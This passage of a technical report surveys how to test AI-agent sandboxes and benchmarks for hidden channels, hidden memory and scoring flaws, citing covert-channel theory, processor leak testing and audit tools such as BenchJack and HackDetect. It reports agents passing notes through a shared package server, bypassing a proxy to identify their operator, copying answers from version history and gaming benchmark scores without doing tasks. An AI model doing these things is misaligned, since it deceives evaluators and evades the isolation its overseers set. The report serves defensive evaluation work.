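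Suppose the sandbox has a hidden yes-or-no variable, and in each of the five specified states one of the ten inputs switches it on without changing anything else. Each of the five extra states is then one input away from a specified state. The 2,244 tests will detect any difference in behaviour that the variable causes, whereas a tester who goes only by the number of states would need the suite of more than 22 million tests.

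The number of tests still grows exponentially with k, and combination locks remain as hard to test as before. The last hidden state of a lock with a six-digit code is five inputs away from the specified states, so the tester needs k = 5 and the same 22 million tests.

Vaandrager and Melse acknowledge that how often real faults lie within a few inputs of known states is an open question. They cite an experiment in which Felix Hübner and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into software for a speed monitor and an airbag controller. Test suites from the W- and Wp-methods were significantly better than random testing at finding faults, even when the faulty system lay outside the assumed domain. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many of the faults were close to known states.

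### Automata with effects

The theory so far assumes that each input leads to exactly one next state. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the W-method to automata whose steps have additional effects, such as non-deterministic automata, where one input can lead to several possible states, and weighted automata, where each step carries a number.

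One example is an automaton that accepts a string of a's and b's if the third letter from the end is an a. A non-deterministic automaton can do this with four states, but an equivalent deterministic one needs eight because it has to keep track of the last three letters. The ordinary W-method has to reach all eight states. The extended method treats each of them as a set of states of the smaller automaton, and it can skip any set that is a union of sets the tests already reach. It therefore needs only four sequences to reach the remaining sets, and the complete suite has 24 tests. As the deciding letter moves further from the end, the extended suite grows with the square of the distance, while the ordinary one grows exponentially.

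The guarantee again depends on distance, since it covers automata in which the chosen sequences, followed by at most k further inputs, reach enough sets of states to form all the others. The two suites therefore have different fault domains. The 24-test suite covers non-deterministic automata, but it covers deterministic machines only if they have at most four states.

This extension is of limited use for an unpredictable sandbox. An automaton of this kind accepts a string if at least one run accepts it, so the same test always gives the same result. For probabilistic systems, the suite requires the exact distribution of outputs. Kocsis and colleagues note that testers can often only estimate this distribution by sampling.

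### Resets that leave something behind

All these suites depend on a reset that reliably returns the actual system to its starting state. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) explicitly assumes this for each test. Replacing a container with a fresh copy resets only the container. The notes that OpenAI's agents left on the package server were still there for later runs. Early versions of the simulated robot arm *Reach* had a faulty reset. If some state survives, a test does not start from the assumed state, and its result may depend on the tests before it. Other users can also change a shared server, which violates the assumption that the system stays the same during testing.

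Without a reset, a tester can sometimes still show that the system has the specified states and transitions. But according to Yannakakis, it may then be impossible to verify that the system started in the right state.

Resets can also make faults harder to find. Gargantini reports that empirical studies advise against methods that rely on resets, because long sequences are more likely to uncover faults in extra states and a reset cuts the sequence short. Hierons, in *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing*, warns that resets may also raise the cost of testing and make it less effective. The short tests of a complete suite give the guarantee, but AI agents can run for many hours, so a developer should add some long runs without resets to look for behaviour that takes time to develop.

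### Outputs that vary between runs

A developer can often make a simulated world repeatable by fixing its random seed, but the tests then cover only that seed. In a sandbox with networks, clocks or several agents, the same test can give different outputs, and the tester has to find out whether the specification forbids any of them.

Yannakakis distinguishes systems that make choices at random from systems whose choices may work against the tester. If the choices are random and the system has a reliable reset, the tester can repeat each test. When a forbidden output is possible on a test, the probability of seeing it approaches one as the number of repetitions grows, but any finite number of repetitions without a forbidden output supports only a statistical estimate. If the choices may work against the tester, testing becomes a game against an opponent, and deciding whether the tester can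 always win may take exponential time. Network delays fit the random case reasonably well, while an agent that alters outputs, as some did in OpenAI's environment, is closer to an opponent.

### Inputs that nobody listed

The W-method tries every input on the tester's list and no others. A turnstile has few enough inputs to list them all, but an agent that can run programs has too many possible actions. If OpenAI's developers had tested the package server with a list that contained "install a package" but not "store a note", they would not have found the message board at any value of k.

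Many inputs also carry data, such as a file name or a number. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* shows how a complete suite for ordinary finite machines can also be enough for machines that take such inputs. The tester must assume a finite set of conditions that the machine may apply to the data and a finite set of rules by which it may compute outputs. This helps if the server distinguishes, say, only between names that exist and names that do not, but it does not help with a condition the tester has left out. If the server treats one particular file name of eight lower-case letters differently, a single input would reveal it, but there are about 209 billion such names. A small k therefore means little if the list of inputs has to be enormous.

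Sometimes a known component limits which inputs can reach the component under test, as when a proxy forwards only certain requests to a server. Larrauri and Bloem have developed a method that tests the second component only with sequences the first can produce. In their experiments, it handled combined systems of up to a thousand states and clearly outperformed black-box methods. But the tester has to be able to observe every connection to the component under test, so the method's requirements aren't met if there is an undeclared channel.

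### Hidden states that are hard to reach

The 2026 cases somewhat support the assumption that hidden states are close to known ones. In Anthropic's environments, a single request to an outside address could have produced an output that the specification excluded. On OpenAI's server, one agent had to store a note and another had to read it. A suite with a small k could have covered both cases, provided these actions were on the list and the tester also observed what the second agent received. Comparing paired runs is a more direct way to check whether one agent influenced another.

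Other behaviour appears only after many inputs. OpenAI's package server became unavailable only after heavy traffic from many agents, and tests that reset the system after a few inputs would never have produced that load. A disk that slowly fills up, or a program that fails after a certain number of requests, works like the counting turnstile. If the failure takes 10,000 requests and nothing looks different before then, the last hidden state may be thousands of inputs away from any specified state. No developer can run a complete suite for a k that large, although a single long run might reveal the fault.

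## Testing for undeclared channels and hidden memory

Testers need to compare runs to determine whether one of the two agents in the package-server example affects what the other sees. A complete test suite cannot settle the question because it only compares each output with the outputs the specification allows. A similar comparison between runs can reveal hidden memory, which is stored state that affects the sandbox's behaviour but is missing from its description.

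### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program someone else owns. The customer can use wrong results as evidence that the program works badly, but will generally notice nothing if it passes the data to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a program to leak data. The first is memory, since a program that stores data from one call can release it in a later one. The program could also write a file, send a message or encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It could signal by locking files, because another program can check whether a file is locked. It could also vary how heavily it used the machine, and another program could observe the change in speed. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel,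 because nobody intended it to carry information.

Total isolation would prevent all this, but Lampson considered it impractical because even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed that any program a confined program calls must itself be trusted or confined. By this rule, developers who let several isolated agents use one package server have to trust the server not to pass information between them. Lampson thought the number of channels in an operating system was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", but he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

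### From noninterference to a paired-run test

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published a definition that does not depend on a list of channels. As SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, explains it, one party is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence what the other sees afterwards. For agents A and B, let w be any sequence of their actions, and let w∖A be the same sequence without A's actions. A does not interfere with B if, for every w,

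what B sees in w = what B sees in w∖A.

If B does the same things in two runs but A does different things, removing A's actions leaves the same sequence in both, so B should see the same thing in both. If it doesn't, at least one run violates the equation. A developer can therefore test for an undeclared channel by holding fixed everything the specification says is relevant to B, varying what A does, and comparing B's observations.

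A single run cannot show a violation. Suppose the specification allows the server to take between one and three seconds to deliver a package, and B waits three seconds. That delay is permitted, and it is evidence of a channel only if B would have waited one second had A been idle. The developer needs a second run to find that out. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the general point that forbidding particular behaviours cannot capture security properties of this kind. A server that always chose its delay according to A's activity, but kept it between one and three seconds, would pass every conformance test.

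### Running the test on two agents

To test the package server, the developer restores it and the containers to the same starting state before each run. A script replaces agent B and performs a fixed series of actions. In the first run, agent A is idle, and in the second it fetches twenty obscure packages. The developer records everything the script receives, including error messages and delays.

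The script is necessary because an AI model may act differently each time, even in identical conditions, and one small difference in what it sees can change all its later actions. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean calls the treatment of causes in such definitions "very tricky" and concludes that the programs themselves have to count as inputs. The developer therefore has to hold B's program fixed as well. It also helps to run the test several times with A idle, to learn how much B's observations vary anyway.

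If the script only fetches packages, B receives the same files in both runs and the test passes. If the script also reads the server's log, B sees A's twenty requests in the second run and none in the first, so the test fails and the developer has found the channel. The test can reveal this channel only if A does something that the server records and B does something that would show the record.

If each agent has 30 possible actions, there are 900 combinations of one action by A and one by B. The developer can cover many of them at once by letting A perform all its actions before B performs all of its own, then narrowing down which actions caused any difference. This shortcut can miss a channel if a later action erases the effect of an earlier one.

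A paired-run test could also have shown that OpenAI's package server let agents see one another's installations, even if no one had thought of the server as a possible message board. The test script would have had to check the server's records.

### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) describes a systematic way to choose which actions to test. The developer makes a table with a row for each attribute of each shared resource and a column for each operation. An R in a cell means that the operation refers to the attribute, so the operation's result may reveal something about the attribute. An M means that the operation can modify the attribute.

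The next step adds indirect references. If one operation refers to an attribute that another modifies, the first may reveal whatever the second referred to. The developer adds an R for each such case and repeats the step until no new entries appear. The matrix for the invented package server looks like this, with indirect references in brackets.

| Attribute | Fetch a package | Read the log |
|---|---|---|
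| Stock of packages | R | (R) |
| Log of requests | M, (R) | R |
| Current load | R, M | R, M |

The R in the top right is there because the log may record whether each fetch succeeded, which reveals something about the stock. The R under "Fetch a package" is there because someone reading a long log may slow the server, so fetch time can depend on the log's length.

Only a row with both an R and an M can be a channel between the agents. Neither operation changes the stock, so the first row cannot be one. The log is a candidate because A can change it by fetching a package and B can detect the change by reading it. B can detect the load only if it can measure time. Kemmerer also requires a way for the two sides to start communicating and keep their actions in order, and says that finding one takes imagination. The developer then has to check who may perform each operation, because the columns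 do not show this. If only an administrator could read the log, B could not use it to see A's requests directly.

In Kemmerer's example, which has eight operations on files, the method finds a channel from a process that may read a file but not write it to one that may write the file but not read it. The first process can signal by opening the file for reading, because this prevents the second from locking the file, and the second can tell whether its attempt to lock it succeeded. Kemmerer and others also used the method on the design of a secure network device. They found channels with a typical capacity of 20 bits per second and a worst case of 5,000, and the designers blocked or slowed them. Even at 20 bits per second, an AI agent could send a 160-character note in about a minute.

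Kemmerer uses the matrix to analyse a timing channel, but it cannot show whether an effect on speed is large enough to measure. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a UT Austin lecture, says that the matrix works for channels through stored data but not for timing channels. Kemmerer also assumes a single processor that runs one process at a time, which isn't true of containers on a modern server.

The matrix's most important limit is that it cannot list an attribute nobody knows about. A developer who filled it in from the two-agent sandbox's specification would leave out the log. Kemmerer says the method increases confidence but does not guarantee that it finds every channel. In his file system example, the formal specification had an attribute that the plain English version lacked. The program code can have further side effects, such as changes to the tables that manage memory. A developer should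 therefore fill in the matrix from the code or from observation of the running system where possible.

In a sandbox, testers can use the matrix to choose which pairs of actions to try first, and the paired-run test may reveal an effect that has no row in the matrix. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the matrix to the design of a real computer, the Honeywell Secure Ada Target, and compared their strengths.

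### A test for hidden memory

Memory can carry influence from earlier events to later ones, much as a channel carries it from one agent to another. If the declared state includes everything the sandbox remembers that matters, then knowing how it reached that state should not improve a prediction of what it does next:

P(next observation | declared state, action, history) = P(next observation | declared state, action).

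To test for hidden memory, the developer brings the sandbox to the same declared state in two ways, performs the same action each time, and compares the results. Suppose the declared state of the package server is "running, fully stocked, no requests in progress". The developer first tests the server right after a fresh start, then tests it after a fresh start followed by 5,000 requests that have all finished. In each test, the developer fetches one package and records a failure if the server doesn't answer within five seconds.

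Suppose the developer runs each history 200 times and sees 20 failures (10%) after the fresh start and 40 (20%) after the 5,000 requests. The overall failure rate is 60 out of 400, or 15%. If history made no difference, the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be

√(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.036.

The observed difference is 0.10, so z = 0.10/0.036 ≈ 2.8. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, in about one in 200 tests. The developer has good evidence that the server retains information that the declared state leaves out.

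This calculation assumes independent runs. Hidden memory could violate that assumption by carrying over from one run to the next, so each run should start from a fresh copy of the server and any storage it uses. The developer should also randomly interleave runs of the two histories. Otherwise, a host computer that slows down during the day could make one history look worse than the other.

The result does not identify what the server retains. Its disk may be filling up, for example. The developer could add free disk space to the declared state and repeat the test with equal free space in both histories. If the difference disappears, disk space probably explains it. The test also cannot find a hidden component that behaves the same way whatever happened before, such as an internet connection that is always open.

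### Noise, timing and repeated testing

Random variation makes a channel harder to find but does not close it. An account on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, describes a demonstration in which words typed into one process appeared in another a little later, with an occasional wrong letter. The processes communicated through the computer's handling of memory, and suitable coding could have corrected the errors. Lampson likewise observed that a program can communicate reliably through any nonzero effect on the system's performance, however small. A small difference in B's delays may therefore matter, although its size limits how fast A can send information.

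Finding small differences takes many runs. If the true failure rates after two histories are 10% and 20%, a test with 200 runs per history and the usual 5% significance level detects the difference about 80% of the time. If the rates are 10% and 12%, the developer needs about 3,800 runs per history for the same chance. A test that finds no difference therefore means little unless the developer reports how large a difference the test could have detected.

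Repeated testing causes the opposite problem of false alarms. A developer who makes 100 comparisons at the 5% level should expect about five of them, even if the sandbox has no hidden memory. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the required z from about 2.0 to about 3.5. The server's result of 2.8 would no longer be significant on its own, but the developer could repeat that comparison with fresh runs and count only the new results.

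### Testing processors against a written contract

Researchers have developed paired-run testing furthest for computer processors. A processor's official description, its instruction set architecture, defines what each instruction does to the stored data. It leaves out much of the internal machinery, such as the caches that keep recently used data available for quick access. The processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts executing them early. If a prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the caches may still hold traces of the work, which another program can detect by timing its own memory accesses.

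Forbidding every such effect would be pointless, because all fast processors have some. Researchers instead write a contract that states what an observer may learn. Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, test whether a processor keeps to it. For every program p, every two sets of input data d and d′, and every internal starting state c, the contract requires that

if Allowed(p, d) = Allowed(p, d′), then Observed(p, d, c) = Observed(p, d′, c).

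"Allowed" is the information the contract permits to leak, and "Observed" is what an observer can measure on the processor. If two runs have the same "Allowed" information, their "Observed" measurements must also match.

A similar contract for the package server might allow B to learn how busy the server is but nothing else about A. The developer would then compare runs in which A fetches different packages of the same size at the same times. Any difference in what B sees would be a leak the contract doesn't permit.

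Revizor tests a processor in four steps:

1. It generates a short random program and a set of random inputs.
2. It runs the program on a software model of the contract and groups the inputs that should be indistinguishable.
3. It runs the program on the real processor with each input and records which parts of the cache have changed.
4. It reports a violation if two inputs in the same group leave different traces.

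Revizor compares hardware traces only with other hardware traces, so the tester does not need to know how the processor works inside. However, Revizor cannot directly set the processor's internal starting state c, and *Hide and Seek with Spectres* (2023) explains that each run changes that state for the next one. Two inputs may therefore produce different traces only because different runs came before them.

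To check for this, Revizor swaps the two inputs and runs the sequence again. For example, if the 100th and 200th inputs gave different traces, it runs each in the other's position. If both inputs give the same trace in the same position, the earlier runs caused the difference, and Revizor discards it. A developer testing a sandbox for hidden memory would be looking for such differences.

### What the processor tests found

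Oleksenko and colleagues used Revizor to test two generations of Intel processors. Within hours, and often within ten minutes, it rediscovered several known families of leaks, including Spectre, which exploits the processor's wrong predictions. It also found new variants. The team then tested an assumption behind several proposed defences, that a write leaves the cache unchanged until the processor has confirmed that the write should happen. Revizor found a violation on the newer processor but not on the older one.

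Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, extended the method to parties the processor is supposed to keep apart, such as two virtual machines, or an ordinary program and the operating-system kernel. They ran 304 test campaigns on six Intel and AMD processors, taking over 20 billion measurements in 88 machine-days. They found four new leaks and all six known types that could occur in the set-up. Two of the new leaks contradicted AMD's claim that its processors were free of that type.

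Another of the new leaks revealed hidden memory. On one AMD processor, the speed of an ordinary program's operations depended on values that the kernel had written up to about 32 writes earlier. The official description gives an ordinary program no access to these values, so the processor must have kept them, or something derived from them, in internal state that the description omits. The researchers did not need to know about this state beforehand to run the test. When they published, they still did not know what caused the leak between virtual machines.

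Switching between the kernel and other programs made the measurements noisier, so the 2025 study compares samples of traces using Pearson's χ² test, which checks whether two samples of categorical data have the same distribution. It begins with 15 traces per input. If a difference appears, it increases the sample to 40, 160 and finally 320, and reports a violation only if the difference persists at every size. This rule left only two false alarms in all the campaigns, although it can miss a leak that the small first sample does not show.

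The same tests can check whether a repair works. Some processors kept data from an earlier division where another program could detect it. Linux developers had nearly adopted a patch that cleared the data at the wrong point when reviewers objected. The tests showed that this patch did not work and that its replacement did.

### How far the method carries over to sandboxes

A processor test that finds no violation may have missed one. In one of the original Revizor experiments, Oleksenko and colleagues found no violation of a particular contract. An anonymous reviewer repeated the experiment and found one, apparently caused by a new type of leak. In the 2025 study, when successful searches were repeated with different random seeds, 4% of the repeats missed the violation. Oleksenko and colleagues also monitored only one kind of cache, so they could have missed a leak that appeared only elsewhere,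 just as a script that never reads the log misses the channel on the package server.

Sandboxes are harder to test than processors for two reasons. First, one run of an AI agent may take hours, whereas the 2025 study made between 800 and 4,500 measurements per second. Second, random search works well on processors because, according to the original study, a leak usually shows up in many different programs. An undeclared channel in a sandbox may work only if A takes one particular action and B takes another. Scripts can make the tests much faster, but they try only the actions written into them.

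Later studies have applied the method to processor designs before they are built. *AMuLeT* (2025) tests simulated designs, and *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) tests open-source designs with an observer who sees only how many clock cycles a program takes. A sandbox developer can similarly run the paired tests on a trial copy before any AI agent enters it.

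Test results can also improve the contract. *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with an empty contract, searches for a leak, adds a clause describing it, and repeats until it finds no more. In the paper's example, a processor stores all zeros in one shared place, which affects its speed. An observer can distinguish an input of 0 from an input of 1, but not 1 from 2, so the new clause states only that an observer can learn whether a value is zero. Earlier tools needed a template listing the possible kinds of leak and could not describe a leak outside it.

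Moreno Sánchez and colleagues claim only that the finished contract covers every leak their tests exposed. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) likewise warns that another method based on a finite set of runs does not guarantee a sound contract, one that includes every leak. Programmers rely on the contract to decide what is safe, and *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) points out that an unsound one can lead them to write insecure code. A developer who adds each newly found channel to a sandbox's specification faces the same risk if others assume the longer list is complete.

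## Using AI agents to look for parts the developer left out

A developer who does not know that the package server keeps a log has no reason to write a paired-run script that reads it. Instead of listing more actions, the developer can put a capable AI agent in the sandbox and ask it to find out what is there.

An agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Like a script, it can't try every sequence of actions, but if it finds an odd entry in a file, it can go straight to the service the entry refers to and skip nearly all the other sequences.

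Checklists have a different weakness, because reviewers tend to judge each item separately. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that flaws which do little harm alone can do more harm together. Unnecessary internet access may not affect a test if nothing useful is online, but it matters a great deal if somebody has published the answers.

Developers can use agents to look for missing parts before or after a run. Before a run, an agent inspects the sandbox, and the developer can fix what it finds before anything depends on the sandbox. After a run, an AI model reads the transcripts, which record what other agents did and saw. Inspection can find paths that no agent has taken yet. Transcripts cover only what happened, but they include conditions that an inspection rarely reproduces, such as long runs and heavy traffic.

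The simplest inspection is a rehearsal of the task. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to take an app through Apple's submission process. The researchers first did two complete dry runs to find faults in the surrounding software. Setting up the agent with the permissions it needed took about eight hours of work and $50 in model usage fees. Such a rehearsal is good at finding broken parts but less likely to find extra parts, because an agent with a working route to its goal has little reason to look elsewhere.

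### An agent inside AISI's own sandbox

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into a sandbox on its research platform. The agent's only task was to learn as much as it could about how and why AISI had deployed it. AISI initially blocked all external network access except for internal proxies, intermediary servers through which the agent could call language models.

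The agent identified AISI by name from domain names in the network configuration and in security certificates. It inferred the full name of the employee operating it from a username in the container's DNS settings, which control how the container looks up network addresses. Hardware identifiers and version strings revealed the cloud provider and machine type. The agent used its own configuration files to work out how AISI routes and authenticates calls to its models. A single API call returned the names of over a thousand fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct an accurate chronology of AISI's research themes.

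AISI presumably knew that all these parts existed, but it had underestimated how much a reader who understood them could learn. A checklist might include "remove the organisation's name from the configuration", but few developers would think to add "remove model names from which somebody could reconstruct our research".

AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found more inventive ways to recover the same information. When AISI added a proxy layer to hide its internal addresses, the agent bypassed it, connected directly to external services, and found AISI's domain name in their certificates. A developer who tested only the proxy would have seen that it hid the addresses and missed the other route. Since the same fact can be present in many places, a better test of a repair is to ask an agent to find the fact again, without saying where it was before.

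AISI could mark the agent's answers because it already knew its own name, cloud provider and staff. Developers often don't have known answers to compare against, so when an agent reports a part that nobody knew about, somebody has to check the report. An agent can easily be wrong about its surroundings, as Mythos 5 was when it decided that the real internet was simulated. If an agent reports that two containers can influence each other, the developer can script the agent's actions and run the paired test described earlier.

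An inspecting agent also needs to be contained. AISI notes that agents with access to outside services could include sensitive information in their requests. An agent told to look for ways out should therefore work on a trial copy that holds no real credentials.

### Auditing a benchmark before anyone runs it

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a procedure for scoring the results. Its sandbox should let an agent earn a high score only by doing the tasks, but designers often leave this requirement unwritten. Wang and colleagues built an auditing agent, BenchJack, to test whether benchmarks meet it. They first reviewed reported cases in which AI systems had scored well without doing the tasks, and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes.

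| Class of flaw | What the designers overlooked |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment, or even a process |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The evaluator interprets or runs material that the agent controls |
| Prompt injection of an AI judge | Text in the agent's answer can sway the model that grades it |
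| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts an answer because it contains expected words |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The scorer checks for something easier than the task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The evaluator relies on signals that the agent can influence |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has rights that the task does not require |

A reference solution that the agent can reach is a component that the specification leaves out. Several of the other classes of flaw involve an undeclared channel from the agent to its own score. Weak string matching and logic gaps are faults in the scoring program, which may run exactly as written.

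Wang and colleagues turned the eight classes of flaw into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, but someone has to answer them again for every new benchmark and every revision. BenchJack automates this work in three stages. The first, reconnaissance, sets up the benchmark and maps where the evaluator handles anything the tested agent controls. The second scans the benchmark for the eight classes and records the location and severity of each flaw it finds. Fixed search rules help with some classes but are poor at finding logic errors, so the auditing agent also has to read the code.

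In the third stage, BenchJack builds a working demonstration that gets the highest score without doing the tasks. The demonstration must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model under evaluation. Wang and colleagues chose this goal because a score is much easier to verify than a written finding. A sandbox developer could similarly hide a marked file outside the declared boundary and ask the agent to return its contents.

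BenchJack audited ten widely used benchmarks in areas such as programming, web browsing and operating a desktop computer. It reported 219 distinct flaws and produced a working demonstration for every benchmark. Nine of the demonstrations got almost perfect scores without solving any task, while the tenth, for AgentBench, stayed below 90%. The demonstrations are stronger evidence than the total of 219, because the auditing agent decided what to record as a flaw and how severe it was. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, so the total is also a poor measure of how badly a benchmark fails.

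### What a repair leaves open

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original demonstrations stopped working. But when BenchJack audited the repaired versions, it found new ways to obtain the score, and only four repairs had cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. Two well-known programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, remained highly vulnerable. The repairs that lasted were in benchmarks that already had strong isolation and predictable scoring. Where the agent and the evaluator shared a process, changing the code did not help much because the flaw was in the design.

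Wang and colleagues then alternated audits and repairs for three rounds on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The share of vulnerable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. These four benchmarks were more securely designed than the others, so three rounds may not be enough elsewhere.

The zero means only that BenchJack could no longer build a working demonstration of a flaw. Although such a demonstration proves that a flaw exists, the lack of one doesn't show that none remain. Both the auditor and the repairer ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a kind of flaw that it tends to overlook could survive every round.

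### From exposure to a misleading score

Somebody has to read the transcripts to learn which flaws affected results that a developer already has, because inspection before a run cannot show this. Transcripts have become very long. *Transect* (2026) describes one evaluation, of an agent doing machine-learning research, that produced 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The main agent delegated work to other agents 79 times, and 89% of the tokens came from this delegated work, so a reviewer who read only the main agent's part would have missed most of what happened.

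HackDetect, the auditing method of Shao and colleagues, uses an AI model to search such records for a chain of three events. First, the sandbox exposes information or controls that the task should have withheld. Second, the agent uses them. Third, the agent receives a misleading score, which implies an ability it did not need.

HackDetect first filters for events that may matter, such as an agent reading a private file. A model then examines each event together with the task's rules, the submitted work and the score. The model must cite evidence for each step linking the event to a misleading score, and a separate check rejects citations to events or files that do not exist. If an agent read a hidden file but its answer does not depend on that file, HackDetect does not label the score misleading. A score can also be misleading when the agent has not used anything it should not have, as in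 WildClawBench, where an empty submission received full marks.

Shao and colleagues measure the effect on the score as

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. In one test they constructed, the task was to work out from data which variables cause which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 otherwise, so G was 0.621. The submitted code looked like a legitimate solution. As with the shared random-number generator in the epidemic models, the fault lay in a consequence of the simulated world's own code, and a reviewer had to understand the generator to see it.

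Shao and colleagues could calculate G in only five cases, where it ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. Most transcripts have no comparable score without the shortcut, so these values are not an estimate of the average for agent benchmarks.

HackDetect examined 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. The share with a supported finding ranged from zero in several benchmarks to 67.0% of passing runs in Frontier Science, where agents often found the paper a question came from and copied its solution. For five other benchmarks, Shao and colleagues had selected transcripts that already looked suspicious, so those rates don't represent the benchmarks as a whole.

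To check the method, Shao and colleagues labelled 53 Frontier Science transcripts by hand and found 38 cases of copying. HackDetect flagged 31 transcripts, 29 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.94. Its recall, the share of real cases it detected, was 0.76, so it missed about a quarter of the cases even in a benchmark where copying is common and fairly easy to recognise.

### Why an unused path still counts

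HackDetect's rule about unused files suits its purpose of deciding whether a score is misleading. A developer checking whether the sandbox matches its specification needs a different rule, under which an exposed file or an open connection is a divergence whether or not an agent uses it. Very few of Anthropic's runs reached outside organisations, but the open internet connection was a divergence in every environment that had it.

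Whether an agent uses a path also depends on the agent. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a programming test in which researchers deliberately left the network open and the project's version history in place. Agents succeeded in 39 of 60 trials (65%), compared with 50% when the researchers enforced isolation. In 19 of the 39 successes, the agent used at least one of the open paths. Seventeen of those agents took the solution from the version history and seven fetched source code over the network, so at least five did both. A smaller model used the paths much less often under the same conditions. A developer who read only the smaller model's transcripts could have concluded that the sandbox was almost fully isolated.

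A stronger agent can find a path that earlier agents ignored, even if the sandbox hasn't changed. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents, scoring or surrounding software changes.

Developers also learn of such paths without looking for them. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes a test environment for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. In early versions, an agent could discover which public game it was playing, search the web, or start a second copy of the program that connects to the game. The researchers found one clear case of unintended access to information and one apparent use of a second copy. They closed the paths they had found, but stress that this does not formally prove the environment is secure. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, which uses a later version, adds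 that an agent might still recognise a public game from what it sees. Changing the container would not prevent this, because the agent would already know the game.

### How well automated readers recognise flaws

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, measured how accurately AI models detect several kinds of flaw by reading transcripts. They wrote instructions for four scanners, each of which has a model read a transcript and grade one type of problem from 0 to 3. The scanners look for access to the answer, broken tools, unclear requirements for the answer's format, and tasks that an agent can pass by guessing. The first two can reveal extra, missing or broken components, while the last two mainly concern defects in the specification itself.

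Five people graded transcripts on the same scale, including 742 in the final test, and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flaw. The scanners ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table lists recall, then precision. Mohl and colleagues adjusted both for how they had selected transcripts.

| Type of flaw | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.42 / 0.62 | 0.75 / 0.37 |
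| Tool failure | 0.74 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 0.15 |
| Unclear answer format | 0.25 / 0.37 | 0.45 / 0.31 | 0.61 / 0.30 |
| Open to guessing | 0.93 / 0.62 | 0.44 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 0.58 |

The tool-failure scanner is the closest to a search for broken parts, and its results are poor. With GPT-5.4, it found about three-quarters of the cases, but roughly five of every six flags were wrong. The recall figure is also very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.00) because people had confirmed only ten such cases.

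The human grades are not a perfect standard either. In the final test the graders could see the scanners' output, which may have made the two agree more often. On an earlier set of transcripts, which the graders had assessed without that output, GPT-5.4 found only 53% of the cases of access to the answer, even though Mohl and colleagues had used those transcripts to develop the scanners. The two sets covered different benchmarks, so the difference does not prove that seeing the output influenced the graders, but it is a reason not to rely on the higher figure from the final test.

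Many false alarms occurred because the scanners lacked context. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, deliberately leaves some software for the agent to install. The GPT-5.4 scanner often reported the missing software as a tool failure, while the Sonnet scanner correctly treated it as part of the task. Both scanners flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, a computer security test in which agents are supposed to look for hidden information. A scanner needs the specification as well as the transcript to recognise a divergence, so developers should provide both.

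Mohl and colleagues report verified issues of varying seriousness in five benchmarks. In CORE-Bench, the program that draws the charts often already contained the answer that an agent was supposed to obtain by running an analysis. In SWE-bench Verified, some agents could read the official fix in the project's later version history. The graders saw only a potential ambiguity in KernelBench, and the problem in Terminal-Bench was a single task where an agent had a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly.

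A scanner also cannot detect anything that left no mark on the transcript, such as an error in the scoring program or a connection that no agent tried. Inspecting the code as well as the transcripts can help. Mohl and colleagues cite BenchGuard, an auditing tool whose recall on one scientific benchmark rose from 83.3% to 91.7% when it received full transcripts as well as the benchmark's files. On a second benchmark, where only transcript summaries were available, the effect was inconsistent.

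### What an agent may leave out of its report

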